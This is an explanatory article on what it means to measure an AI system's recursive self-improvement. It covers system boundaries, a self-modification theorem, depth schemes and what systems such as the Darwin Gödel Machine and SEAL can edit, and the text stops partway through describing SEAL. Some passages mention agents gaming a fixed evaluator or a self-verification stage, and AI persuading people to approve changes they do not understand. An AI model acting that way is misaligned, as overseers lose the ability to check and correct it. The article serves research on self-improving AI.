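# Measuring how far an AI system can redesign its own architecture

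## The parts of an AI system and what it means to redesign them

An AI system redesigns itself when it changes the code, training methods or network structure that determine how it works. Researchers mostly call this recursive self-improvement. The idea is about as old as AI research, but for decades it was largely theoretical. Programs built on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do it to a limited extent. They rewrite their own instructions and tools, and some contribute to the software that companies use to build later models. Whether a change counts as self-redesign depends on which part changed and what the change did.

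### From the weights to the hardware

The core of an AI agent is its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of a neural network acts on the next. A training program sets the weights to random values, then repeatedly adjusts them to give better outputs.

The architecture is the layout of the network's layers, connections and operations. Research engineers at the company that builds the model usually choose a variant of the transformer, a layout from 2017 that most language models share. People also use "architecture" loosely for the plan of a whole system, so a claim that an AI "redesigned its own architecture" may mean that it changed only the program around the network.

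The learning rule determines how the weights change in response to errors. Most training uses some form of gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, then moves the weight a little in that direction. Machine-learning researchers devise these rules, and the engineers who run the training tune their settings.

Training also needs data and a pipeline, the steps that collect and filter text, code and worked problems and feed them to the network. The network usually trains for a long stage on general text, then for shorter stages that reward wanted behaviour. The developer's data and training teams design all of this, sometimes using material generated by other models.

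Training produces the base model, the network on which an agent runs. By itself, the model takes in a text, returns a text and stops. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when someone invokes it once. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program that supplies this loop. In a coding agent, it contains the instructions that open every session, the tools for reading files and running tests, a store of notes from earlier work, and the rule for when to stop. Application developers write it in ordinary code and plain English. The agent can also read and edit the scaffold's files, which is why Chen and colleagues regard changes to the scaffold as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

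The outermost part of an AI system is its hardware, which consists of chips, memory and the links between them. Engineers at chip companies design most of it, and no agent can alter a chip by editing a file.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the parts of an AI system that present agents most often change. An agent at time t is a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold has four components, Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, Tₜ, gₜ): prompts, memory, tools, and remaining control logic such as safety constraints. The notation leaves out the agent's passing state, such as a half-finished plan, which normally disappears when the task ends. It also has no separate symbol for architecture or hardware, so it takes both as given.

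A system's design is everything that determines how it works and learns: its architecture, learning rule, training pipeline, scaffold and hardware. It does not include the weights, because the design produces them.

### Learning, self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes whenever it opens an empty file. The agent's first fix fails the tests, and its second passes. This changes the programmer's code but not the agent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this kind of revision local improvement, because the second attempt was better than the first but nothing carried over to later tasks.

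**Ordinary learning** occurs when the developer collects thousands of such fixes and trains the base model on them. The weights change and the agent gets better at fixing bugs, but the architecture, learning rule and scaffold stay the same. Ren and colleagues' formal definition counts weight updates as self-improvement whenever the agent's own behaviour supplied the training signal, but their history of the field reserves "true self-improvement" for systems that rewrite their own operating logic or learning algorithms. The narrower definition suits the question of redesign better, because under the broader one any model that trains on its own output has redesigned itself.

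**Self-modification** is any lasting change that a system makes to its own design, for better or worse. Suppose the agent's logs show that it spends most of its time opening files one by one to find the right function. It writes a search tool and adds it to its own scaffold, where it stays for every later task. The tool may help, or it may return so many irrelevant matches that the agent does worse. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses the term more narrowly, for changes that bring no improvement, such as when a computer virus rewrites its code to escape detection.

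**Self-improvement** is self-modification that raises performance on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because, as Yampolskiy points out, a general-purpose program can get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. For example, the search tool might speed up work on large programs and slow it down on small ones. Making such claims exact requires three terms from testing.

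- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can attempt the same work and receive comparable scores. SWE-bench, for example, takes real problem reports from open-source software and counts how many of them an agent resolves.
- A baseline is the score against which researchers compare a new result, usually that of the original system under the same conditions. Without one, nobody can tell whether a score of 40% owes anything to the search tool.
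- A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in choosing the change. It guards against overfitting, in which a change exploits quirks of the tasks that selected it and brings nothing on new ones.

The gain from a change is then the score of the changed system minus the score of the original, both on held-out tasks. If the original agent resolves 30 of 100 unseen bugs and the agent with the search tool resolves 36, the gain is six percentage points.

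A description of what a redesign is meant to do is a poor guide to how much it will improve the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions, produced two versions that were both meant to make file editing finer-grained. One scored 23.3% on SWE-bench and the other 40.5%, according to *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which takes the figures from the system's own report.

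**Recursive self-improvement** is self-improvement in which the improved system makes the next improvement, and does so better or faster because of the last one. The coding agent, for example, has so far chosen what to add by looking at its latest failed task and writing a tool for it. It now rewrites that procedure so that it reviews its last hundred failures, groups them by cause and writes a tool for the most common cause. This changes the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes to the design, but doesn't directly fix any bug.

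The literature differs on how much more than this the term requires. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised system for further work and further improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) asks whether a kept change alters how the next improvement is made. Neither condition requires the next improvement to be any better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction from Duan and colleagues that addresses this. Recursion is structural when an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement, and effective when it produces better successors on a comparable budget and under independent assessment. Reading the coding agent's new procedure is enough to establish structural recursion, but establishing effective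 recursion requires running the old and new procedures side by side.

The boundary is less clear in coding agents than the definitions suggest, because the agent edits its own scaffold with the same skills it uses on other people's programs. A search tool that helps it find a faulty function in a customer's code may also help it navigate its own. If that improves the agent's next self-edit, the tool has had a recursive effect even though the improver's procedure hasn't changed.

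Recursive structure also guarantees little about the size of the improvement. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then runs on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be no gain. The figures are illustrative, but he expects the same pattern from self-improvement that leaves the underlying algorithm unchanged. He reserves "recursive" for systems that get better at getting better, and knew of none in 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which adopts his levels, still found in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the top level.

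### From Good's argument to language-model agents

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The passage, which Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, also includes a proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and a forecast that one would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

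Good's forecast failed, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument's weak point is the step from "better machines" to "explosion", since each machine could improve on the last by a smaller margin and approach a ceiling. Yampolskiy recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which is that increases in intelligence must bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next system. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already surpasses every human, so it doesn't address how far weaker machines can improve themselves.

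Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, concluded that attempts at open-ended self-improvement had consistently failed over the following half-century. The most instructive attempt was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, as data that it could edit, and its fleet designs won a wargame tournament in 1981. Lenat also made the control code editable so that the program could improve it, but he reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that this "always resulted in bugs". He removed bad heuristics himself after every twelve hours or so of running time, and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program about 40%.

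Jürgen Schmidhuber moved the idea into machine learning. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, trace a line from his 1987 work, in which evolution searches over learning procedures as well as solutions, through networks that modify their own weights, to the 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the goal "seed AI". In a mailing-list message, *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. A little over two years later, in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished "weak" self-improvement, in which an outside process of constant power works on a growing store of content, from "strong" self-improvement, in which the improving process itself becomes more powerful.

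Language models made experiments practical. Earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, as Ren and colleagues explain, whereas a language model can propose a sensible edit in English or in a programming language. Agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, appeared from 2024 on. Chen and colleagues surveyed papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% appeared in 2026, although their search favoured recent work. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" reached a wider public that year after the AI company Anthropic published figures on how much of its code its own model writes. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports many observers' objection that an agent that writes code on request is far from being able to run the whole effort.

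### The questions a measurement must answer

That objection concerns one of several questions that reports of self-improvement tend to merge. The first is **what changed**. A new search tool and a new learning rule are both self-modifications, but they differ in depth, meaning which parts of its own design a system can change. A result about the scaffold is not evidence that the same system could improve its network.

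**By whom** is a hard question because a redesign can involve people, AI agents, automatic tests and computing facilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that Good's idea concerns a feedback process in technology, and that process can run through all of these without any single program rewriting its own code. The result therefore has to state how much people were involved and where. Chen and colleagues grade systems by who validates a change. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may score changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, or no person may be involved. Nearly all the work they survey falls in the middle grade. For the coding agent, one would also want to know who proposed the search tool, who wrote the tests that approved it, and who trained the base model that wrote it.

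**How far** a system can redesign itself refers to its reach, which is the set of designs it can arrive at from its starting point under its own rules for accepting changes. Reach is different from the number of edits the system makes. An agent can add fifty tools and still run the same loop on the same model, while a short edit to the loop may allow designs that it could never reach by adding tools.

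To measure the **gain** from a redesign, researchers need held-out tasks and a baseline with equal resources. Yampolskiy notes that more memory or a faster processor will improve almost any program without making it better at improving itself. If an agent scores higher after a self-edit but also runs for twice as long, the higher score is little evidence that the edit helped.

The last question is **whether the gain compounds**, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot show. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, separates "does the system act better?" from "does the improved improver improve itself?" and proposes a test for the second. The updated improver revises itself once with the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen, on matched budgets. The successor from the first run must beat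 both the one from the frozen run and its own parent, so that a revision that changes nothing cannot pass. For the coding agent, the test would compare what its new selection procedure produces with and without the lessons from those hundred failures. A positive result would cover only one round, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several to find out whether the gains grow, hold steady or shrink toward zero, as the self-optimising program's did.

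## Where the system being redesigned ends

Suppose a coding agent rewrites every line of its 5,000-line scaffold while its base model, with a hundred billion weights, stays the same. An engineer who regards the scaffold as the system would report a complete redesign, while a colleague who includes the model would report a small change. How far the system redesigned itself can't be measured until someone specifies where it ends. Common usage doesn't settle that boundary. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that people apply "recursive self-improvement" even to AI that makes human researchers more productive.

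### Three boundaries

The narrowest boundary encloses **one program that edits its own code**. Everything the program calls while it runs, including any language model, counts as part of its surroundings, as an operating system would. STOP fits this boundary. It uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, and its designers also run it on its own code. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* notes that the language model stays unchanged, but this boundary places the model outside the system being redesigned.

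A wider boundary encloses **a base model with its scaffold**, which Ren and colleagues write as θ and Σ. The improver, the part that writes the updates, may be inside this boundary or outside it. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* sorts systems by what writes the update. In SEAL, a language model generates the material that updates its own weights, so the agent changes itself. In GEPA, a separate optimiser rewrites the agent's instructions. This is one program modifying another if the boundary encloses only the agent, and a system modifying itself if the boundary also includes the optimiser, though the optimiser never changes. In Hyperagents, the improver can be edited along with the agent that does the tasks.

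The widest boundary encloses **a development organisation in which AI does part of the work**. Its parts are people, models, tests, data and data centres. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists the jobs that AI would have to take over before a model could build its successor alone. Data scientists work on theory, coders put it into practice, systems engineers scale up small trial models, other staff find or generate training data, and safety teams check the result. Some of this work is far from programming, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Because the organisation's staff can already change almost any part of its AI systems, how much of the work AI does is a more informative measure here than which parts change.

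### Three hard cases

The same event can be a complete redesign on one boundary and no redesign at all on another.

| Case | One program | Base model with scaffold | Development organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent rewrites its scaffold around a frozen base model | Self-modification, possibly complete | Partial self-modification | A change to one of the organisation's tools |
| A search program designs networks other than itself | No self-modification | None, unless the agent then runs on the new network | Self-modification, if later AI systems use the network |
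| A model writes training code for its successor | No self-modification | None, because one agent has made another | Self-modification, and recursive if the successor makes the next improvement better or faster |

The Gödel Agent is an example of the first case, since it rewrites the code that coordinates its work but not the model that this code calls. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, judge its self-modification partial because the agent's behavior depends on both the code and the model. Their reasoning suggests that the boundary should include every part that sustained improvement might eventually have to change. A boundary around the code alone is then adequate for a claim about the program but misleading for a claim about the agent's abilities, since many of those come from the model. The edited agent is still the same system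 in an ordinary sense, because it keeps the same model and most of its old parts.

In network search, a program proposes network layouts, trains them, scores them and keeps the best. The program does not change during the search, and the network it finds does not replace it. Yet Zhang and colleagues list network search as an example of weak recursive self-improvement. That label makes sense only if the search program and the network are parts of one system.

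Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model's proposals with search and automatic scoring, is harder to classify. It did not rewrite itself, but some of its results improved computing infrastructure used in AI development, which changed the wider process that produces Google's AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people supplied AlphaEvolve's objectives, infrastructure and means of evaluation, so even if the system is defined as broadly as possible, AlphaEvolve did only part of the redesign.

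The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried the third case. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that trained it, which Conitzer attributes largely to the small scale of training available to him. The AI could carry out many of the steps of building a model, but it didn't change itself, and the model it built could not have taken over its job.

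A-Evolve-Training is closer to a working loop. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that it modestly improved a language model with 30 billion parameters over four rounds of experiments, using the results of earlier experiments to change how it approached later ones. Whether that is self-improvement depends on whether the trained model and the program running the experiments count as one system. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The definition does not require a program to edit itself.

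### Does complete self-modification require a complete self-description?

A system that can change anything inside its boundary seems to need access to everything inside it. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in July 2026. They start from a problem John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas organisms produce offspring as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. Von Neumann proposed that machines above a critical level of complexity can do the same.

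His design for such a machine includes a blueprint of the machine itself. A constructor builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs both in order. The offspring receives a body and a copy of the blueprint, so it can reproduce in turn.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same structure to self-modification. Their theorem concerns "complete directed self-modification". A system has this capacity if, for any region of its source code and any new content, it can work out and carry out the edit that writes the content there, leave everything else unchanged, and keep the same capacity afterwards. They make two assumptions:

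- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code, or with any part of it.
- **Directedness.** The system computes each edit itself, from its current code and its inputs. This excludes random mutation and edits by an outside programmer. It allows a reward signal from outside, which can help the system choose an edit but doesn't give it access to its code.

The proof then has four steps.

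1. A system that can make every edit can also make the empty edit, which changes nothing.
2. The result of the empty edit must match the original symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to output its own complete source code.
3. A finite program cannot contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole.
4. The description must still come from inside the system, by self-containment. The system must therefore store a description from which another of its parts can rebuild the whole.

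Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system must consist of a working body H and a stored description φ(H) of that body, and that H must include an interpreter that expands the description.

This may sound circular, but short programs already do it. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. One in the Python language fits on a line:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

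The first half stores a template with a gap, marked `%r`. The second half fills the gap with the template and prints the result, which is the whole line. The program can reproduce itself from a shorter template because it uses the template twice, as the pattern to print and as the text to insert.

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem makes the trick general. Take any computable procedure f that turns each program into another program. The theorem guarantees a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does:

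φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. If f turns any program x into "print x", then e is a quine. If f turns x into "simulate x for at most T steps", then e simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator V, which scores the simulation, and a modifier M, which edits the code in response. Each round then produces a successor:

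e′ = M(V(Sim(e)))

Sim is the simulation, which ends after at most T steps. The construction shows that a program can examine and edit itself, but whether e′ is better than e depends on V and M.

The second step of the proof is open to objection because Zhang and colleagues assume that each round ends with the program writing out a whole successor, which then runs in its place. A program that edits one line of its file in place performs the empty edit by doing nothing, so it never has to reproduce the rest of the file. The theorem therefore applies to systems that rebuild themselves in full, but less clearly to systems that patch themselves.

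Zhang and colleagues also make an explicit exception for a system that receives its own code from outside, such as through a hardware instruction that reveals the running program or an operator who feeds a model its own weights. Coding agents are in much the same position, because they open their scaffold's files with commands that the operating system provides. They need no internal description, and the theorem does not limit them. Zhang and colleagues answer that a system that depends on such external support is not autonomous.

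That answer also depends on the boundary. If the operating system counts as part of the agent, the agent supplies its own code, but a complete description must also cover the operating system. Zhang and colleagues recognise that bringing more functions inside the system gives it more to redesign and more room to adapt, but also makes it more complex and leaves more to describe.

### What the theorem leaves open about real models

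Zhang and colleagues call the capacity for this kind of self-examination the introspection threshold. They conjecture that, within their formal model, no system can sustain recursive self-modification without it. They also judge that current language models have not been shown to cross it, based on the models' architecture rather than on Kleene's theorem. A model's weights are far larger than the text it can read at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights. The difference in size alone doesn't rule out crossing the threshold, because Zhang and colleagues allow the description to be compressed.

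Behavioural tests don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues review a test by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests the first model has some privileged access to itself. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no such advantage. Even a clear positive result would show only that a model can predict what it will do, which is much less than being able to reproduce the program and weights that produce its behaviour.

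The theorem also has little bearing on partial redesign. An agent that can rewrite its search tools but not its weights may still improve a great deal. Building a successor doesn't require a self-description either. Zhang and colleagues note that, in their formal setting, a single step that outputs a ready-made program can install any new engine. Similarly, the AI in Conitzer's trial needed a method for training a model, not a copy of its own weights.

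### Is the successor the same system?

The question resembles the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the originals is left. A standard response is to specify which kind of continuity matters, such as continuity of material, form or function. An edited scaffold usually keeps most of its code and its base model. A new base model trained from random weights has none of the old model's weights, though it may have the same architecture and do the same job.

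*The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity can be coherently defined in several ways, including as the running instance, the model or the persona (the character the AI presents). A company that gives a new model an old model's persona has replaced the system if the model defines it, but not if the persona does.

A system's function can survive even when all its code changes. Zhang and colleagues describe how a program can replace the engine it uses to modify itself without losing that ability at any stage. The program first stores the new engine as inactive data, then passes control to it, and the new engine overwrites all of the old one.

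Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, calls the successor a "child" in his interview with the Harvard Gazette. He points out that developers might also ask each generation to refine the definition of "better", and that after a few generations the descendants could be quite different from their ancestors. Improvement would then be harder to measure, because ancestor and descendant may have different aims. Researchers can still compare them on a fixed outside measure, but a higher score would not show that either system was better by its own standard.

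Recursive improvement requires only that the successor take over the work of improvement and do it better or faster, whether or not it is the same system as its predecessor. Recording which design came from which, and what produced each change, is therefore more useful here than deciding whether two designs count as the same system.

### Objections to the "self", and a reply

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is supposed to be. He takes up Chen and colleagues' point that every improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgement. Something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it. He argues that a fully enclosed loop would behave like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because agents with the same training don't add enough variety. He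 also claims that a model cannot yet generate signals of the same quality for every layer of its own architecture.

His evidence includes a study in which research agents persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. This gives reason to doubt that such agents can direct their own research, but it doesn't measure the quality of their signals layer by layer. His question about the boundary still stands, because if people wrote the tests that select each change, a boundary around the agent leaves out part of what makes it improve.

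Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, set a stricter condition when he told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He added that software that refines itself in response to feedback has existed for decades, so small examples prove little about full recursive self-improvement.

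Bentley's condition is too strict as a definition, because a program can improve its own improver while its hardware stays fixed. It is more convincing as a claim about limits, since a system that cannot change its chips or gather real-world results will depend on whoever can. A-Evolve-Training made some progress on the first of his three requirements, but it improved a model's training, not its hardware or real-world testing.

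*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers one reply to both critics: recursion can run through a whole development process, including the people in it. This meets Bentley's requirements by counting the people who design chips and run trials as part of the system, and it answers Salvaggio by including whoever supplies and revises the signals. The article also notes that AI helping with research doesn't establish that better AI makes the help more effective, and that neither establishes that the process could sustain itself with little human direction.

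A problem with this reply is that such a wide boundary makes a great deal of ordinary technology recursive. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, calls this weak recursion. Smiths used iron to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. Strong recursion requires a technology to plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which according to the article has never happened. The article raises the question of who specifies the tasks that AI performs inside a laboratory. If researchers choose them to meet goals that managers have set, the evidence supports only weak recursion.

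The line between the human and AI parts of a redesign may be hard to find in practice. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility may pass to AI so gradually that there is never an obvious "last" model built by humans. Conitzer asks whether it would still be recursive self-improvement if people only supplied hardware and approved each step. He worries that they might approve steps they don't understand because the AI argues that they are safe, and doubts that a judge deciding on bail would overrule a program that labels the defendant high-risk. A record of who approved each change would overstate the human part in a redesign unless it also included how often people rejected or altered what the AI proposed.

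## Which of its own parts a system can change

Depth concerns which parts of its own design a system can change. An agent that can rewrite only its opening instructions has little depth, while one that can also rewrite its tools, the procedure that proposes its edits, and the way its base model trains has much more. Depth does not depend on how many changes a system makes or on whether they help.

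Researchers have proposed several overlapping schemes for sorting the parts of itself that a system can change. Even so, the same system can look like a deep self-modifier under one scheme and a shallow one under another.

### Four schemes

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner at time t by five components, sₜ = (Aₜ, Hₜ, Zₜ, Fₜ, Mₜ). The learner can modify each of them.

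- Algorithmic changes (A) affect how the learner updates, including its update rule, its training schedule and settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each step.
- Representational changes (H) affect which functions the learner can express, for instance through new input features or a memory that it consults.
- Architectural changes (Z) affect how information flows. They include the depth and width of a network, but also planning modules and the routing of requests to tools.
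- Substrate changes (F) affect the underlying machine and its memory.
- Metacognitive changes (M) affect the filter that selects, orders and approves all other changes.

Wang and colleagues use the example of a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Switching from plain gradient descent to another step rule is an algorithmic change, because it affects only how the learner searches among the polynomials it already has. Raising the degree from two to three is a representational change, because it lets the learner switch between classes up to three times along the line instead of two. The difference matters to Wang and colleagues because their main theorem gives the conditions under which a learner that keeps enlarging its options can still learn from limited data. Engineers call both the learning rate and the number of layers "hyperparameters", but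 only the number of layers changes what the network can represent.

Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by what the system improves. In 393 papers it improves during deployment, by revising its answers, adjusting its weights for the task at hand or rewriting its scaffold. In 340 it generates data or rewards for a training stage. Another 318 concern the evaluator, meaning the tests or judges that define "better", and 139 concern AI research itself. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety. Crossing the first four categories with their three grades of human involvement gives a grid of twelve cells. Few papers fall in the cell they consider most consequential, where systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review. The counts are approximate because most of the sorting used keyword rules, with corrections by a single annotator.

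Duan and colleagues, in *The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), use a ladder instead of a grid. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which presents a system that builds reusable skills for agents with bodies, describes the ladder's five levels as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. It places its own system on the first three levels and does not claim that it reaches the fifth.

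The most explicit ladder comes from robotics. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, split a robot into a task-execution system, which turns a task into action, and an improvement procedure, which changes that system. The improvement procedure has three stages. One adapts the scaffold, one trains the models, and one verifies each proposed change and decides whether to keep it. The levels then depend on which half changes and on how widely the effect holds:

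- L0: the robot makes no lasting change on its own.
- L1: it changes its task-execution system, with an effect on one task.
- L2: it also changes its improvement procedure, with an effect on the same task.
- L3 and L4: these repeat L1 and L2 with effects across several tasks.
- L5: an independent evaluator also confirms, under controlled conditions, that later improvement has become more effective over successive rounds.

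Zhou and colleagues found no work in the literature that meets their full definition. Their ladder measures more than the depth of a change. L2 and L4 require a deeper change than L1 and L3, but the step from L1 to L3 concerns how far a benefit transfers, and the step to L5 concerns whether improvement has sped up. A robot that rewrote its whole improvement procedure but gained nothing from it would therefore rank low on the ladder, even though the change was deep.

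### Where the schemes agree and disagree

All four schemes distinguish changes to the part that performs the task from changes to the part that produces or approves changes. Wang and colleagues give the approving part its own axis, Chen and colleagues give it a category, and both ladders put changes to the improvement process near the top.

The papers disagree about where the evaluator belongs. The five-axis scheme puts both the rule that approves an edit and the rule that decides which edits to consider on its metacognitive axis. Chen and colleagues separate the evaluator from everything else because they regard it as the field's common weak point. Zhou and colleagues let the robot rewrite its own verification stage, but an outside evaluator that the robot can't read, train on or modify has to judge the rewrite. Otherwise the verification stage could learn to satisfy its own standard without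 improving.

The schemes also differ on hardware, which only the five-axis scheme includes. Zhou and colleagues' formal state contains weights, scaffold, improvement procedure and stored experience, but not the robot's body. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* notes, however, that other surveys of embodied AI treat the body as able to evolve.

The architectural axis of the five-axis scheme covers both the wiring of a neural network and the routing of requests between tools. It therefore does not distinguish an agent that adds a tool to its scaffold from one that adds a layer to its own network, though only the second has changed its architecture in the narrow sense.

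The classifications differ widely on the Darwin Gödel Machine. On the five axes, most of its edits are architectural. Chen and colleagues' scheme places it under improvement during deployment because it evolves a scaffold, even though the edits happen in benchmark runs before anyone deploys the agent. Zhou and colleagues count a part as belonging to the improvement procedure only if the system uses it solely to improve itself. If their rule extends to coding agents, almost everything that the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit belongs to its task-execution system, so its edits count as shallow even when they make it better at editing itself. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* gives the machine full marks for having a "meta-level modifier", but that term requires only that an AI-driven process propose the changes, which is a much weaker condition than being able to change that process.

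STOP can edit only one program, but that program is the improver, which *Dalek* (2026) describes as receiving itself as input. STOP would therefore rank below almost every coding agent on a count of editable parts, but near the top of a ladder based on the improvement process.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes a system by how long its changes last, how much of it can change and how far the improvement loop closes, and points out that these need not increase together. This is better than ranking systems on a single scale. Depth works best as a list of the parts a system can change. One system is then deeper than another only if its list contains everything on the other's list and something more. In many pairs, neither system is deeper in this sense, and ranking them anyway hides what each can do.

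### What five systems can edit

This side-by-side comparison of the lists covers four systems that rewrite scaffolds and SEAL, a language model that writes its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger et al., 2025) introduced SEAL.

| System | Parts it can edit | Parts that stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The code of the improver program | Base model, scoring function, the tasks that the score depends on |
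| Gödel Agent | The running agent's code, including its problem-solving logic and its self-editing logic | Base model, overall goal, the tasks and the feedback from them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including tools, prompts and workflow | Base model, the step that writes instructions for each self-edit, benchmarks, archive, choice of parents |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Task agent and improver, including prompts, tools, memory, output parsing, error handling, control flow and the pattern of model calls | Base model, evaluator, task data, number of rounds, choice of parents in the main runs |
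| SEAL | Its weights, through training data that it writes; in one experiment, some training settings too | Network layout, gradient descent, the format of its edits, test questions, the outer training loop |

None of the five systems changes its tasks or its scoring. The four scaffold systems also do not change the base model, and SEAL does not change its scaffold. None can alter the layout of the network it runs on, so none can redesign its own architecture in the narrow sense.

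DGM-Hyperagents is a direct extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the difference in depth between them is exact. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, write the production of a new agent in each system as follows, where a is the parent, a′ the child and 𝒜 the archive of earlier agents and their scores:

- Darwin Gödel Machine: instr ← InstrGen(a), then a′ ← a.Modify(a, instr)
- DGM-Hyperagents: a′ ← a.Modify(a, 𝒜)

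InstrGen is a human-written prompt that a model uses to write one detailed plan for improving the agent's coding in general. The prompt includes the agent's code, the log of one failed task and the official tests for that task. The agent then carries out the plan and can improve how it does so, but it can't change the prompt used to produce plans. The coding agent that learned to group its last hundred failures by cause could not have adopted that method here, because InstrGen always includes only one failure.

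In DGM-Hyperagents, the improver is part of the program it edits, and its starting instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the codebase. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control version with the rule a′ ← a⁰.Modify(a, 𝒜), where a⁰ is the initial agent. The original improver therefore produces every child, however much the parent has changed. The full system uses the parent a in place of a⁰, which lets it pass on a better way of improving itself.

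Zhang and colleagues merge the task agent and the improver to avoid a regress. If a separate improver edits the agent, something else has to edit the improver, and adding a third system only moves the problem up a level. The merged system still has fixed parts. They acknowledge that any working system has some boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. They kept the evaluator fixed partly to stop agents from gaming it and partly to make runs comparable. In a side experiment, they also let agents rewrite the rule that chooses parents, but they call those results preliminary.

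### How change below the scaffold works

Below the scaffold, systems usually change their weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists methods for models that adapt while in use. Some adjust only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals between other layers. Some train adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the effect of a much larger set. Others update every weight in the network. All of these count as learning, not redesign, as long as people chose the learning rule and the data. SEAL and the self-referential weight matrix give the network some control over how it learns.

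SEAL has an inner loop that turns new material into a weight update and an outer loop that teaches the model to write better updates.

1. The model reads a passage of text and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. An ordinary training program takes a copy of the model and trains it on the self-edit by gradient descent.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its score shows how useful the self-edit was.
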